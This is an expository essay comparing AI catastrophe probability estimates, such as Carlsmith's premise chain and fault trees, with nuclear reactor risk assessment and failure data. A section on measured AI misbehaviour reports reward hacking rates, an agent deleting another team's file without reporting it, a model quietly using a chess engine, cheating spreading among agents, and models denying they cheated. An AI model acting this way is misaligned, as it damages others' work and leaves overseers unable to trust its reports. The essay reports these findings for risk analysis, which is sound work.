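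Some of that difference is about values, because whether the permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on what a good future is. Carlsmith saw little reason to defer to forecasters on that question. Even if the superforecasters had accepted Carlsmith's 95% for that premise, their figures would have implied a probability of only about 1.2%. The bigger disagreement is over whether a trillion-dollar failure would happen and whether humanity could recover from it.

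Wording seems to matter too. In the same project, the group gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, by 2070, and an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by then. These answers don't contradict each other, because the definitions differ, but it isn't obvious that they differ enough to explain why one estimate is twice the other. The group also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control general AI by 2200, if such AI exists by 2070.

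The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave when asked about all six together. The two figures need not match, because a forecaster whose answer is the median on one premise may give an extreme answer on another. But critics of Carlsmith's method would expect the multiplied figure to be lower.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, named the problem several years before Carlsmith's report. His example was a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which implies an overall chance of about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

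Yudkowsky blames such failures on three habits. When people estimate the probability of a later stage, they don't adjust enough for the earlier stages having happened. A Trump who had won the early contests would be a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August 2015. People also overlook other routes to the outcome, although Yudkowsky did not think this mattered much in Silver's case. Finally, they prefer moderate probabilities, so an author can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

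A preference for moderate numbers can lower the estimate when an author splits one premise into two. Suppose the right figure for a premise is 40%. If it is split into two equally likely parts, each should get about 63%, because 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40. An author who cautiously gives each part 50% ends up with 25% for the original premise. The chain rule is still correct, but the inputs have changed without new evidence.

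One surprising election is weak evidence for a general fallacy, and some people defend the method. Yudkowsky had also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. In a reply published with Yudkowsky's post, Kaufman said that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, that one route was much more likely than the others, and that nobody should call the method a fallacy without more examples. A reader added that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, had used the method all the time.

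Soares applied the charge to Carlsmith. If people try to look reasonably uncertain about every step, the overall probability for n steps tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares suspected that the number of steps had largely determined it.

Carlsmith anticipated some of this. An appendix to the report compresses the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65% for feasibility, 35% for alignment difficulty and 20% for disempowerment on a catastrophic scale. The product is again about 5%. Carlsmith admits that this is weak reassurance, because someone who has spent months with one set of numbers will tend to choose a second set that matches. Carlsmith also points out that a short argument can mislead by hiding how many things have to happen.

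Soares estimated 77% using the three-premise version, then worked through Carlsmith's six premises, expecting a lower number, and got 69%. The longer list lowered the estimate by 8 percentage points, even though Soares was watching for the effect. But Soares was still more than 60 points above Carlsmith, so the number of steps explains only a little of their disagreement, and most of it must be about AI and how people would respond to it. The gap is wider for Kokotajlo, who shared the worry about multiple stages. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44% and the overall estimate was 65%, although catastrophes that don't fit all the premises could account for part of the difference.

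### Whether catastrophe or survival is the long chain

A deeper objection is that Carlsmith lists the conditions for catastrophe when he should list the conditions for safety. An outcome looks less likely when many things must all happen first, so his list makes catastrophe look unlikely, while a list of conditions for safety would make it look likely.

In an example from Soares, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Somebody trying to be moderate might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. Multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares didn't endorse these numbers, but used them to show that similar caution about each step can produce opposite conclusions.

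Carlsmith's appendix also restates the argument in terms of survival, with humanity avoiding the catastrophe if any one of the six premises is false. This is the same argument, so it doesn't answer Soares. With an even chance at each step, the probability of survival is still 63 in 64.

Eli Lifland, a reviewer whose overall estimate was 30%, made a similar complaint by comparing the future to a strategy board game, in which good players think about positions from which they would be likely to win. Lifland argued that for AI, such a position would be one in which nobody is likely to deploy a system that disempowers humanity. Carlsmith's premises instead encourage readers to think about whether a particular system will disempower humanity, and to forget how many companies and governments might each get a chance to deploy one. Carlsmith agreed that reaching a stable position matters, but thought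 that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too much else, including human misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI.

Carlsmith replied to Soares that some outcomes do require many separate things to happen. Multiplying the probabilities is right if, for example, somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Other outcomes have a common cause, and a good argument makes that cause a premise. In Silver's case, the premise might have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner. Carlsmith also objected that Soares's list depends on the unstated premise that humanity needs all three items. For instance, people might still survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem.

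Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, gives a much longer list of things that have to go right, including a workable plan for using AI to prevent later disasters, enough time to carry it out, and a leading organisation that can tell real alignment solutions from false ones. Soares accepts that the items are correlated, since a world competent enough to manage one would probably manage others. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the items' separate probabilities, and adding items can't lower it below the chance that Soares has misjudged humanity's competence. Soares still put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. A reader posting as titotal replied that Soares's list assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, which is one of the main points in dispute.

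The opposite of the multiple-stage fallacy is to add up too many routes to catastrophe. Suppose somebody lists ten ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each a 10% probability. Adding them gives 100%, but if the routes are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 65%. If they all depend on the same condition, such as a failure to notice that a system is deceptive, the chance could be as low as 10%.

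Arguments of this type often don't give a probability for each route, which makes the error harder to catch. For example, MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) includes among its central claims that AI capable of science and mathematics could quickly outperform humans. It calls this claim disjunctive, on the grounds that several advantages, including speed and mathematical ability, would each be enough. That may be true, but the number of advantages matters less than whether any one of them would be enough.

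Reactor analysts can usually tell from the plant's drawings whether a gate is an AND or an OR, but Carlsmith and Soares have no comparable drawing of how events would combine to cause an AI catastrophe.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016) nevertheless drew a fault tree for superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. They took the method from established risk analysis, including nuclear safety, and the tree's structure from the published literature on superintelligence.

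Their top event is a major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that has gained a decisive advantage over humanity. It requires six conditions to hold together:

- AI that improves itself can become superintelligent.
- Somebody builds an AI capable of starting that process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
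- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

So far this resembles Carlsmith's list, though the two describe different events. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on AI that improves itself. Barrett and Baum assume for their model that humanity's loss of control is not in itself a catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith gives a 95% chance that it would be.

Barrett and Baum's method differs lower in the tree, where they divide the conditions into alternatives. The self-improving AI could have a new design or be a simulation of a whole human brain, which would require scanning the brain, turning the scan into a digital model and running the model. An attempt to make an AI's goals safe could fail because of a mistaken theory, a coding error or sabotage, among other causes. The tree therefore combines conditions that must all be met with alternatives of which only one is needed. The arguments over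 Carlsmith's chain seem to call for this combination.

"And" and "or" are easy to confuse in such a model. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. They then restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* nobody containing it. If each failure had an independent 50% chance, the probability that containment fails would be 75% under the first version and 25% under the second.

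In another part of the tree, Barrett and Baum make the uncertainty explicit with gates labelled "AND/OR?". One of these joins the failures of four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into an AI before it starts improving itself, such as safe goals, stable goals and openness to correction. If any one measure is enough, all four must fail before the AI is unsafe, and the gate is an AND. But developers may need all four, because safe goals are useless if they later change. Then a single failure makes the AI unsafe, and the gate is an OR. If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the probability that the AI is unsafe is about 6% with an AND gate and 94% with an OR gate. Barrett and Baum suggest that analysts could calculate each version and give each a probability, but that probability would again be a matter of judgment.

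They do not estimate any of the probabilities in the tree, explaining that many are highly uncertain and that rigorous estimates would take much more research. They expect the tree to be useful in the meantime for showing where research is needed and where people could intervene, for example by setting up boards to review dangerous projects. They still want numerical estimates eventually, but leave them to later work.

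## Where the numbers come from: failure records, tests and expert opinion

Barrett and Baum drew their fault tree but left its probabilities to later work. An engineer at the same stage with a reactor's fault tree can look up most of the component failure probabilities. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) lists them for the pumps, valves, generators, batteries and circuit breakers in US nuclear plants. Idaho National Laboratory produced the list for the NRC, which uses the figures in its own risk models of the plants.

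### Counting the failures of diesel generators

Emergency diesel generators have one of the fuller failure records, because plants start them many times a year, mostly for tests. The data cover 234 generators at 95 plants. Between 2006 and 2020, these generators had to start 61,363 times and failed to do so 136 times, or about once in 450 attempts. Ma and colleagues separately count failures in which a generator started and then stopped, and they distinguish the first hour of running from later hours.

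| Failure | Number | Starts or hours | Average estimate | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does not start | 136 | 61,363 starts | 0.0022 per start | 0.0015 to 0.0030 |
| Stops in the first hour | 172 | 53,343 hours | 0.0033 per hour | 0.0011 to 0.0066 |
| Stops later | 155 | 137,584 hours | 0.0012 per hour | 0.0004 to 0.0023 |

A generator that has to start and then run for 24 hours would therefore fail about 3% of the time, mostly after the first hour. That is about three times the round figure of 0.01 for each generator at the imaginary plant. Losing both generators would be about eleven times as likely if they failed independently and nobody repaired them.

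Before counting generator failures, analysts have to agree on what belongs to a generator. Ma and colleagues include the engine, the electrical generator, its output breaker and the systems that supply fuel, oil and starting air. They leave out the room's ventilation and the sequencer, which connects equipment to the generator in a set order. An analyst who uses their figure has to enter those items separately in the fault tree.

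The counts come from a database of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body to which the plants report failures. The laboratory's staff review the reports and correct suspect entries. Only the institute's members can open the database, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but not the failure reports behind it. The plants' owners can check both, and in 2020 a group of them sent the NRC a list of concerns about the data. The NRC agreed with some and changed parts of its analysis.

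### Turning a count into a probability distribution

Generators whose true probability of failure per start is slightly above or below 0.0022 could also produce a record of 136 failures in 61,363 starts. Analysts therefore replace the single figure with a distribution over the possible values.

For failures on demand, such as a generator that won't start, analysts use a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, α and β, act like prior evidence of α failures and β successes, and its average is α / (α + β). For rates, such as failures per hour of running, analysts use a gamma distribution, which is equivalent to having seen α failures in β hours. Its average is α / β.

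The published beta distribution for a diesel generator failing to start has α = 23.8 and β = 10,700, which gives an average probability of 0.0022. These parameters are much smaller than the record's 136 failures and more than 61,000 successes because some plants have more reliable generators than others. If all 234 generators were identical, the whole record would apply to each of them, and the 90% range would be roughly 0.0019 to 0.0026. Ma and colleagues instead use empirical Bayes, which estimates from the records how much the plants differ. The resulting distribution is wider because it describes what an analyst should expect at a plant whose own record is still unknown.

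The same approach can handle failures that have never happened. Check valves, which let water flow in one direction only, had to open 44,791 times in the data and always did. Few engineers would enter a probability of zero, since that would remove the failure from the fault tree. Ma and colleagues use a standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, which in effect adds half a failure to the record. Half a failure in 44,792 attempts gives a probability of about 0.000011. The convention is somewhat arbitrary, but with so many successful openings it can add only a small error, and the top of the 90% range is only 0.000043.

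### Updating the figure with one plant's record

Once a plant has a record of its own, analysts can combine it with the industry distribution by Bayesian updating. The industry distribution is the prior, meaning what the analyst believed before looking at the plant's record. If the plant then has k failures in n starts, the new distribution is:

Beta(α + k, β + n − k)

Suppose the imaginary plant's two generators start 350 times in ten years, which is about average, and fail to start four times. An average plant would have had less than one failure. The calculation is:

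- α = 23.8 + 4 = 27.8
- β = 10,700 + 346 = 11,046
- average = 27.8 / (27.8 + 11,046) = 0.0025

The plant's record alone suggests a failure probability of 0.011, five times the industry average. The update raises the estimate by only 13% because the prior is equivalent to data from more than 10,000 starts, and the plant adds 350.

For the gamma distribution, the analyst adds the new failures to α and the new hours to β. Suppose the same two generators run for 800 hours beyond the first hour and stop four times. The published distribution has α = 3.83 and β = 3,250, so the new average is 7.83 / 4,050, or 0.0019 per hour, an increase of 64%. The four failures have more effect here because plants differ more in how well their generators keep running, which makes the industry's experience a weaker guide to any one plant.

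It is harder to say whether 13% is the right response to four failed starts. If the plant is typical of the industry, it has about a 1% chance of at least four failures in a decade, so we would expect about one of 95 such plants to have that many by chance. But this plant's generators may have a defect that the others don't share, in which case the industry prior is the wrong one and the updated estimate is much too low. The formula can't distinguish between these cases, so someone has to take the engine apart to check for a defect.

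### Which components are alike enough to pool

The method assumes that components in the failure records and those in the future plant are similar enough to treat as one group. Insurers face the same problem when they choose a reference class, but reactor analysts have enough data to see how much the choice matters.

Some plants have additional generators for use in a station blackout, when the grid and the emergency generators have both failed. Ma and colleagues list five of these separately. These five failed to start in 14 of 625 attempts, about ten times the rate for the emergency generators. An analyst who put both kinds into one group would get a failure probability of 0.0024, which is nearly right for the emergency generators but about nine times too low for the others.

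Old failure records may also not reflect how plants perform now. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* reports that plant performance has generally improved since the 1980s. The laboratory therefore left most data from before 2006 out of its 2020 update. A shorter period would be more current but contain fewer failures.

Generator reliability changed even within the 15 years. Idaho National Laboratory's *Enhanced Component Performance Study* found that emergency generators became less likely to fail to start over the most recent ten years. But start failures became more likely for a smaller group of diesels that power an emergency cooling system in some boiling-water reactors. The laboratory also compares manufacturers and power ratings, and checks whether recent data still fit the distributions that the NRC recommends. Deciding which data to pool still takes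 judgment, but other analysts can test that decision against the records.

Equipment can also perform differently in tests than in actual use. An earlier study of relief valves, which open to release excess pressure, counted both tests and actual demands. Its replacement counts only actual demands, because these better represent how the valves perform in a working plant. This leaves much less data. For one kind of safety valve on the main cooling circuit of pressurized-water reactors, the data from 1988 to 2020 contain four demands, and the valve failed to close after two of them. Ma and colleagues give the probability of this failure as 4%, not 50%, so their prior must have been far below 50% and must have influenced the estimate more than the data did.

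### Nuclear inputs that rest on judgment

Large ruptures are too rare even for this treatment. Ma and colleagues have counts of small leaks from valves and pumps, but they take the ratios of ruptures to small leaks from an earlier edition of their study. In their list, the rupture rate for a valve or pump works out at 2% of its rate of small internal leaks or 7% of its rate of small external leaks. The published uncertainty is correspondingly large, with the top of the 90% range for ruptures about 19 times the median, compared with 1.4 times for a diesel that won't start.

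Ma and colleagues assumed a figure in one case. A relief valve designed for steam may not close properly after water has passed through it, and the industry database can't supply a probability for this. They found that the most pessimistic values for ordinary failure to close in an older database were around 0.1, and assumed an average of 0.1.

A more important example is the break of a large cooling pipe, which can drain a reactor quickly and has never happened at a US power reactor. The NRC asked a panel of 12 specialists for estimates, which it published in 2008. This method, called expert elicitation, adds opinion to a model that otherwise uses counts. The panel could draw on records of cracks and leaks and on physical models of how cracks grow, which constrained its estimates. But the results also depended a good deal on how the NRC averaged the 12 sets of answers.

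Operator error is even harder to estimate, because the chance of a mistake depends on the situation. SPAR-H, a method the NRC uses in its risk models, starts from a standard probability of 0.01 for misdiagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action wrongly. Analysts then multiply by factors for conditions such as stress, time pressure and poor instructions. High stress doubles the probability and a highly complex task multiplies it by five, so an action that combines them has a failure probability of about 0.01. The method makes analysts more consistent and lets reviewers see which numbers they dispute. The multipliers still aren't measurements, although plants can compare some of them with how crews perform in simulators.

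Analysts have no generally accepted method for estimating the probability that control software will fail. Software fails when a situation arises that its designers handled wrongly, rather than by wearing out as a pump does. Analysts could test it statistically. If a program passes n tests drawn at random from the situations it will face, they can be 95% confident that its failure probability is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands would therefore take about 30,000 tests without a failure. Such tests are hard to draw because nobody has a complete list of the situations that a rare accident might produce.

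Most of the entries in Ma and colleagues' list come from counts, so reactor analysis rests on more than opinion. But where the well-measured inputs sit in the fault tree matters more than how many there are. If the operators at the imaginary plant have to start the backup cooling by hand, its 0.1 chance of failing is largely an estimate of human error. If that estimate is wrong, the accident frequency will be wrong by the same factor, however many diesel starts the industry has recorded.

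### Measured misbehaviour in AI systems

AI researchers also count failures, such as reward hacking, in which an AI system satisfies the check on a task without doing what the task was for. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat in this way. Gray Swan gives each model ordinary tasks as an agent, which can take actions as well as write answers. It then averages, across 25 scenarios, the share of runs in which the model cheats.

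OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

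These are measurements of something that could matter for an AI catastrophe, and most of Carlsmith's premises have no such measurements behind them. But for several reasons, the measurements can't yet be used in his chain of premises the way a reactor analyst uses diesel generator failure rates in a fault tree.

AI developers replace models too quickly for analysts to build up much of a failure record. Diesel generators stay in service long enough for analysts to collect 15 years of data, but an AI developer may replace a model within months. Gray Swan lists five new models from 10 to 18 November 2026 alone. An old model's failure rate is also weak evidence of its successor's. The two Gemini 4 models came out six days apart and belong to the same family, yet one cheated more than twice as often as the other. Pooling all 20 models would produce an average, but it would be hard to say which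 future system it described.

A model's measured rate also depends on which scenarios Gray Swan chooses. A start is much the same event at every plant, and the plants' schedules determine how many starts there are. Nobody has a comparable count of the situations in which AI agents work, so Gray Swan has to select some and weight them equally. If a model always cheats in two of 25 scenarios and never in the others, its rate is 8%. The right figure would be zero for a customer whose work never resembles those two scenarios, and 50% for one whose work resembles them half the time.

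Small changes in wording can have a similar effect. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, played chess in what the instructions called a test of "your ability". The model could use a chess engine on the same computer, and it did so in all 20 games without mentioning it. When Hoang changed the instructions to say the test was of its "own reasoning", it used the engine in one game out of ten. The experiment was small, and Hoang found the new wording by trying 41 versions, though the ten games were a fresh test of it.

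Hoang concludes that the original instructions were ambiguous, so the model may not have knowingly broken a rule. A reader, Brendan Long, replied that this is what makes such a model dangerous, because its users need to know in advance that it will do what they meant. Both points seem right, but they make it hard to estimate a probability, because two reasonable people can watch the same game and disagree about whether to count a failure.

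How often AI agents cheat can depend on their teammates as well as on wording. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see what their teammates had done. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. A rate measured in agents working alone could therefore be badly wrong for agents working in teams.

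Even counting how often AI models cheat is harder than counting generator failures, because a generator either delivers power or it doesn't. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that researchers usually rely on people or other language models to spot reward hacking, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. This makes the count much more dependable, but only for the planted loopholes. Asking the models whether they cheated is also unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

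A diesel generator may run under a lighter load in a test than in a blackout, but it can't detect the test and change its behaviour. A language model might, and if it behaves better than it would in ordinary use, the measured rate will be too low. The rate could also be too high, if a model responds to an obvious test as if it were a game. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private so that they don't end up in training data. This stops models from learning the answers, but it also stops outsiders from repeating the measurement.

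### From a cheating rate to a premise

Even a perfectly measured cheating rate for today's models would be a different kind of quantity from the probability of a premise. Carlsmith's premise about high-impact failure, for example, requires more than a trillion dollars of damage. At a rate of 0.8%, a model that carried out a million tasks would cheat about 8,000 times. Whether any of those cases could grow into a disaster depends on what the model could reach, what it was trying to do and how soon somebody noticed. There is no equivalent of a reactor's event tree, which connects a failed generator to damaged fuel, to connect a deleted file to a trillion dollars of damage as definitely.

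The premises also concern systems that don't exist yet. Applying current rates to them requires the pooling assumption again, this time that future systems will resemble current ones. But the argument for worrying about advanced AI is largely that future systems will differ in ways that matter, such as by being better at hiding what they do.

None of this makes the measurements irrelevant, and a reader could use them to update a premise. Take Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty. Suppose a reader thinks that a cheating rate as low as 0.8% would be half as likely to turn up if alignment were very difficult as it would be otherwise. Bayes' rule then gives:

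(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.25

The probability falls from 40% to 25%. A second reader suspects that capable models have merely become better at hiding their cheating, thinks the low rate equally likely in both cases, and stays at 40%. Both readers calculate correctly, but they disagree about the factor of one half, which is an opinion. In the diesel update nobody had to supply such a factor, because the chance of four failures in 350 starts follows from whatever failure probability the analyst assumes.

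### Cyber-risk models that start from benchmark scores

The most systematic attempts to get from AI measurements to step probabilities concern computer crime, where the steps are better understood than in a takeover by AI. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, describe a scenario in which criminals send tailored fraudulent emails to employees of a large US company, get into its systems, install malware and steal data or money. The scenario has six quantities:

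- the number of criminal groups
- the number of attacks each group attempts in a year
- the chance of getting in
- the chance that the malware works
- the chance of achieving the attack's aim
- the damage from a successful attack

The first two give a frequency, much as an initiating event does. Each of the three probabilities is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

Murray and colleagues estimated only the chance that the malware works. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles for which the fastest human team's solving time is known. They picked five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours, and showed them to cybersecurity experts in order of difficulty. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest one a language model could solve, then estimated how likely a criminal group with access to that model would be to succeed. Their baseline for a group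 without a model was 25%.

The estimates were 30% to 35% with the models then available and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Such a model would multiply the expected yearly damage by 1.6 to 2.6 if nothing else in the scenario changed.

The solving times and the records of which puzzles each model has solved are data, and the rest is judgment. The 25% baseline came from professional forecasters. Seven experts answered all the questions, and Murray and colleagues excluded two of them for misreading what was asked. The experts had 15 minutes for each puzzle, including discussion. One put the chance of success on the easiest puzzle at 75%, then lowered it to 30% after talking to the others. Some participants felt that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty pushed them to raise their answers each time.

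The experts worked in two groups, which drew different conclusions from the same evidence. For the second-hardest puzzle, the final answers in one group were 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two remaining answers in the other were both 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that could solve such puzzles. The second thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles, so solving a puzzle is weak evidence about real attacks.

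As Murray and colleagues say, testing the models on more puzzles would not settle that disagreement. They suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may come less from a lack of measurements than from not knowing which measurements are meaningful in practice. That is a useful result for a two-hour workshop, and arguably more useful than the percentages.

The later work is larger and more careful. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) acknowledges that calculating risk directly from a model's capabilities would be preferable, but uses expert elicitation as an intermediate step, citing the nuclear industry's use of it. Experts estimate each quantity on their own, discuss their answers and then estimate again. They also give a range around each best guess, because people tend to be overconfident when giving a single figure.

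*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) puts such estimates into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each item depends on the items that point to it. The network starts with the benchmark score, from which arrows lead to the attacker's chance of success at each stage, the number of attackers and the damage per attack. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, and the model assumes that an attack succeeds only if every stage does.

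This design works well even though AI models are replaced quickly, because the experts' answers are about puzzles rather than a particular model. When a new model appears, an analyst can run the benchmark and get new probabilities without consulting the experts again. The method stops working once models solve the hardest puzzle in the set, because a much more capable successor then gets the same score and therefore the same estimated risk.

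A risk model may contain tens of quantities, each estimated separately for five levels of capability, so a model with 30 quantities would need 150 estimates from every expert. To cover more of these quantities, the cybersecurity study also used language models to simulate experts. Agreement between the simulated and human experts would show that the models imitate experts well, but not that either group's estimates are correct.

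*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, identifies the lack of known outcomes as a problem for both kinds of expert. Without known outcomes, nobody can check whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The nuclear panel on pipe breaks had a similar problem with the breaks themselves, but its members could at least compare their reasoning with a long record of cracks and leaks.

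Cyber models could acquire something of that kind. Attacks are frequent, and people could count some of the quantities in Murray and colleagues' scenario, such as how often fraudulent emails get criminals into a company. To measure the effect of AI itself, Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without a model's help. If 40 teams tried to build working malware in a sealed laboratory and 14 succeeded, an analyst could enter the result into a beta distribution, as with a diesel generator's record. The analyst would still have to argue that the teams resembled real criminals. But two people who disagreed could repeat the study with different teams, whereas no such study is available for the premise that humanity would fail to recover from a trillion-dollar AI disaster.

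## What the analysis includes: system boundaries and missing scenarios

Better data, such as more records of diesel starts, can improve the figures for events already in a model, but they can't show that the analyst left an event out. Suppose that once in 10,000 years, on average, a flood cuts off the imaginary plant's grid power and ruins both diesel generators and the backup cooling. Such floods alone would damage the core at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, more than 300 times the 3 in 10 million from the event tree.

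### What a reactor's boundary provides

A nuclear plant occupies a fixed site, and its owner's drawings give the analyst an inventory of its parts. By Wellock's account, a modern reactor has thousands of safety components, but the inventory is finite and changes only when somebody changes the plant. The plant is also always in one of a few operating states, such as full power, shutdown or refuelling. In each state, the analyst knows which equipment should be running and which may be taken apart for maintenance.

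Physics also limits the list of initiating events. WASH-1400 argued that a large release requires melted fuel, and that fuel melts only if it produces more heat than the coolant carries away. An analyst can therefore ask what could raise the heat output, drain the coolant, stop it circulating, or cut it off from the river or sea that ultimately absorbs the heat. Many events could do this, but any event missing from the list would have to act in one of these ways.

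This boundary belongs to one particular plant, however. WASH-1400 covered only two reactors in detail, but its results were supposed to hold for 98 others. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) note in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, for example, that one of the two reactors had a device that automatically switched off certain pumps if the control rods failed to stop the nuclear reaction. According to the calculation, the device made a core melt after such a failure ten times less likely. But many other reactors didn't have it in 1975, and some still lacked it three years later.

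### Accidents a plant must survive whatever their probability

Engineers also do a separate deterministic safety analysis, which doesn't depend on how likely an accident is. They take a fixed set of design accidents and show that the plant would survive each one. The best known is a complete break of the largest cooling pipe. The analyst assumes that the plant loses grid power at the same time and that one piece of safety equipment also fails, choosing the piece whose loss would do the most harm. The analyst then calculates whether the remaining equipment can keep the fuel cool enough. If it can't, the owner has to change the design, even if such a break is expected only once in a million years.

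Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power with aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic estimates of the wider risk. One advantage of the deterministic guarantees is that they don't require knowing the frequency of an accident that has never happened. Equipment built to handle a huge pipe break may also help in accidents that nobody listed.

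The guarantee covers only the listed accidents, and engineers can pay too much attention to those. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation had yet taken full account of WASH-1400's findings about small pipe breaks and operator mistakes. Six months later, coolant escaped through a stuck valve at Three Mile Island, and the operators misunderstood what was happening.

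### The Lewis committee on completeness

In July 1977, the NRC set up a seven-member committee, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review WASH-1400 and the criticisms of it. The NRC chose members with a wide range of views on nuclear safety. The committee judged the fault-tree and event-tree method sound, but wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when building the trees. It proposed instead that analysts should be able to show, with reasonable assurance, that they have left out only small contributions. An omission counted as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

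Analysts can miss part of the risk because they never thought of an accident sequence, or because they discarded it as too unlikely. The second mistake is easier to check, since someone can roughly estimate how many sequences were discarded and how likely they were, then add up the probabilities. WASH-1400 said that its discarded sequences added little to the total, and Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to doubt this, although they hadn't verified it.

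The committee split over accident sequences that nobody had thought of. In the three years since WASH-1400, analysts had recalculated several known sequences, but nobody had found a new one that would double or triple the risk. The operating record of several hundred reactor-years was still too short for the absence of core melts to prove much, so precursors, the early stages of accidents that stop short of a melt, were better evidence. If the analysts had missed something large, unexpected precursors might have begun to show up, and the committee knew of only one possible case, a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

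Some members concluded that unknown sequences might multiply the estimated risk by a small factor, but not by ten or more. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could show that the chance of a meltdown in a machine as complex as a reactor was well below the limit set by experience.

The committee was also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the risk as WASH-1400 implied. Their effects can be hard to see on a circuit diagram. For example, two cables may belong to separate safety systems but run through the same room, where one fire can burn both.

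None of this proved that WASH-1400's total was too low. WASH-1400 often used cautious values for uncertain inputs, and it gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as the Browns Ferry crew had done. Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the errors that understated the risk outweighed those that overstated it. The Electric Power Research Institute, which works for the electricity industry, replied in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that WASH-1400 had probably overstated the risk, and could not have understated it by as much as a factor of four.

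### What the engineers left out at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake damaged the lines that brought grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Diesel generators should have powered the emergency cooling, but a tsunami flooded them. The plant was left with batteries that could last about six hours, and the reactor cores melted without power to cool them.

Shinozuka, in *Probability and Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plant Catastrophe*, argues that the event-tree reasoning behind the plant's design had several faults. The most important is that the sequence running from earthquake to tsunami to flooded diesels was not in the tree. Engineers had thought about tsunamis, but in a separate calculation:

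| | Design assumption | What happened in 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earthquake | Magnitude 8.0 | Magnitude 9.0 |
| Height of incoming wave | 5.7 metres | 10 metres |
| Height at the plant, 40% more because of the barriers | 8 metres | 14 metres |
| Ground level of key equipment | 10 metres | 10 metres |

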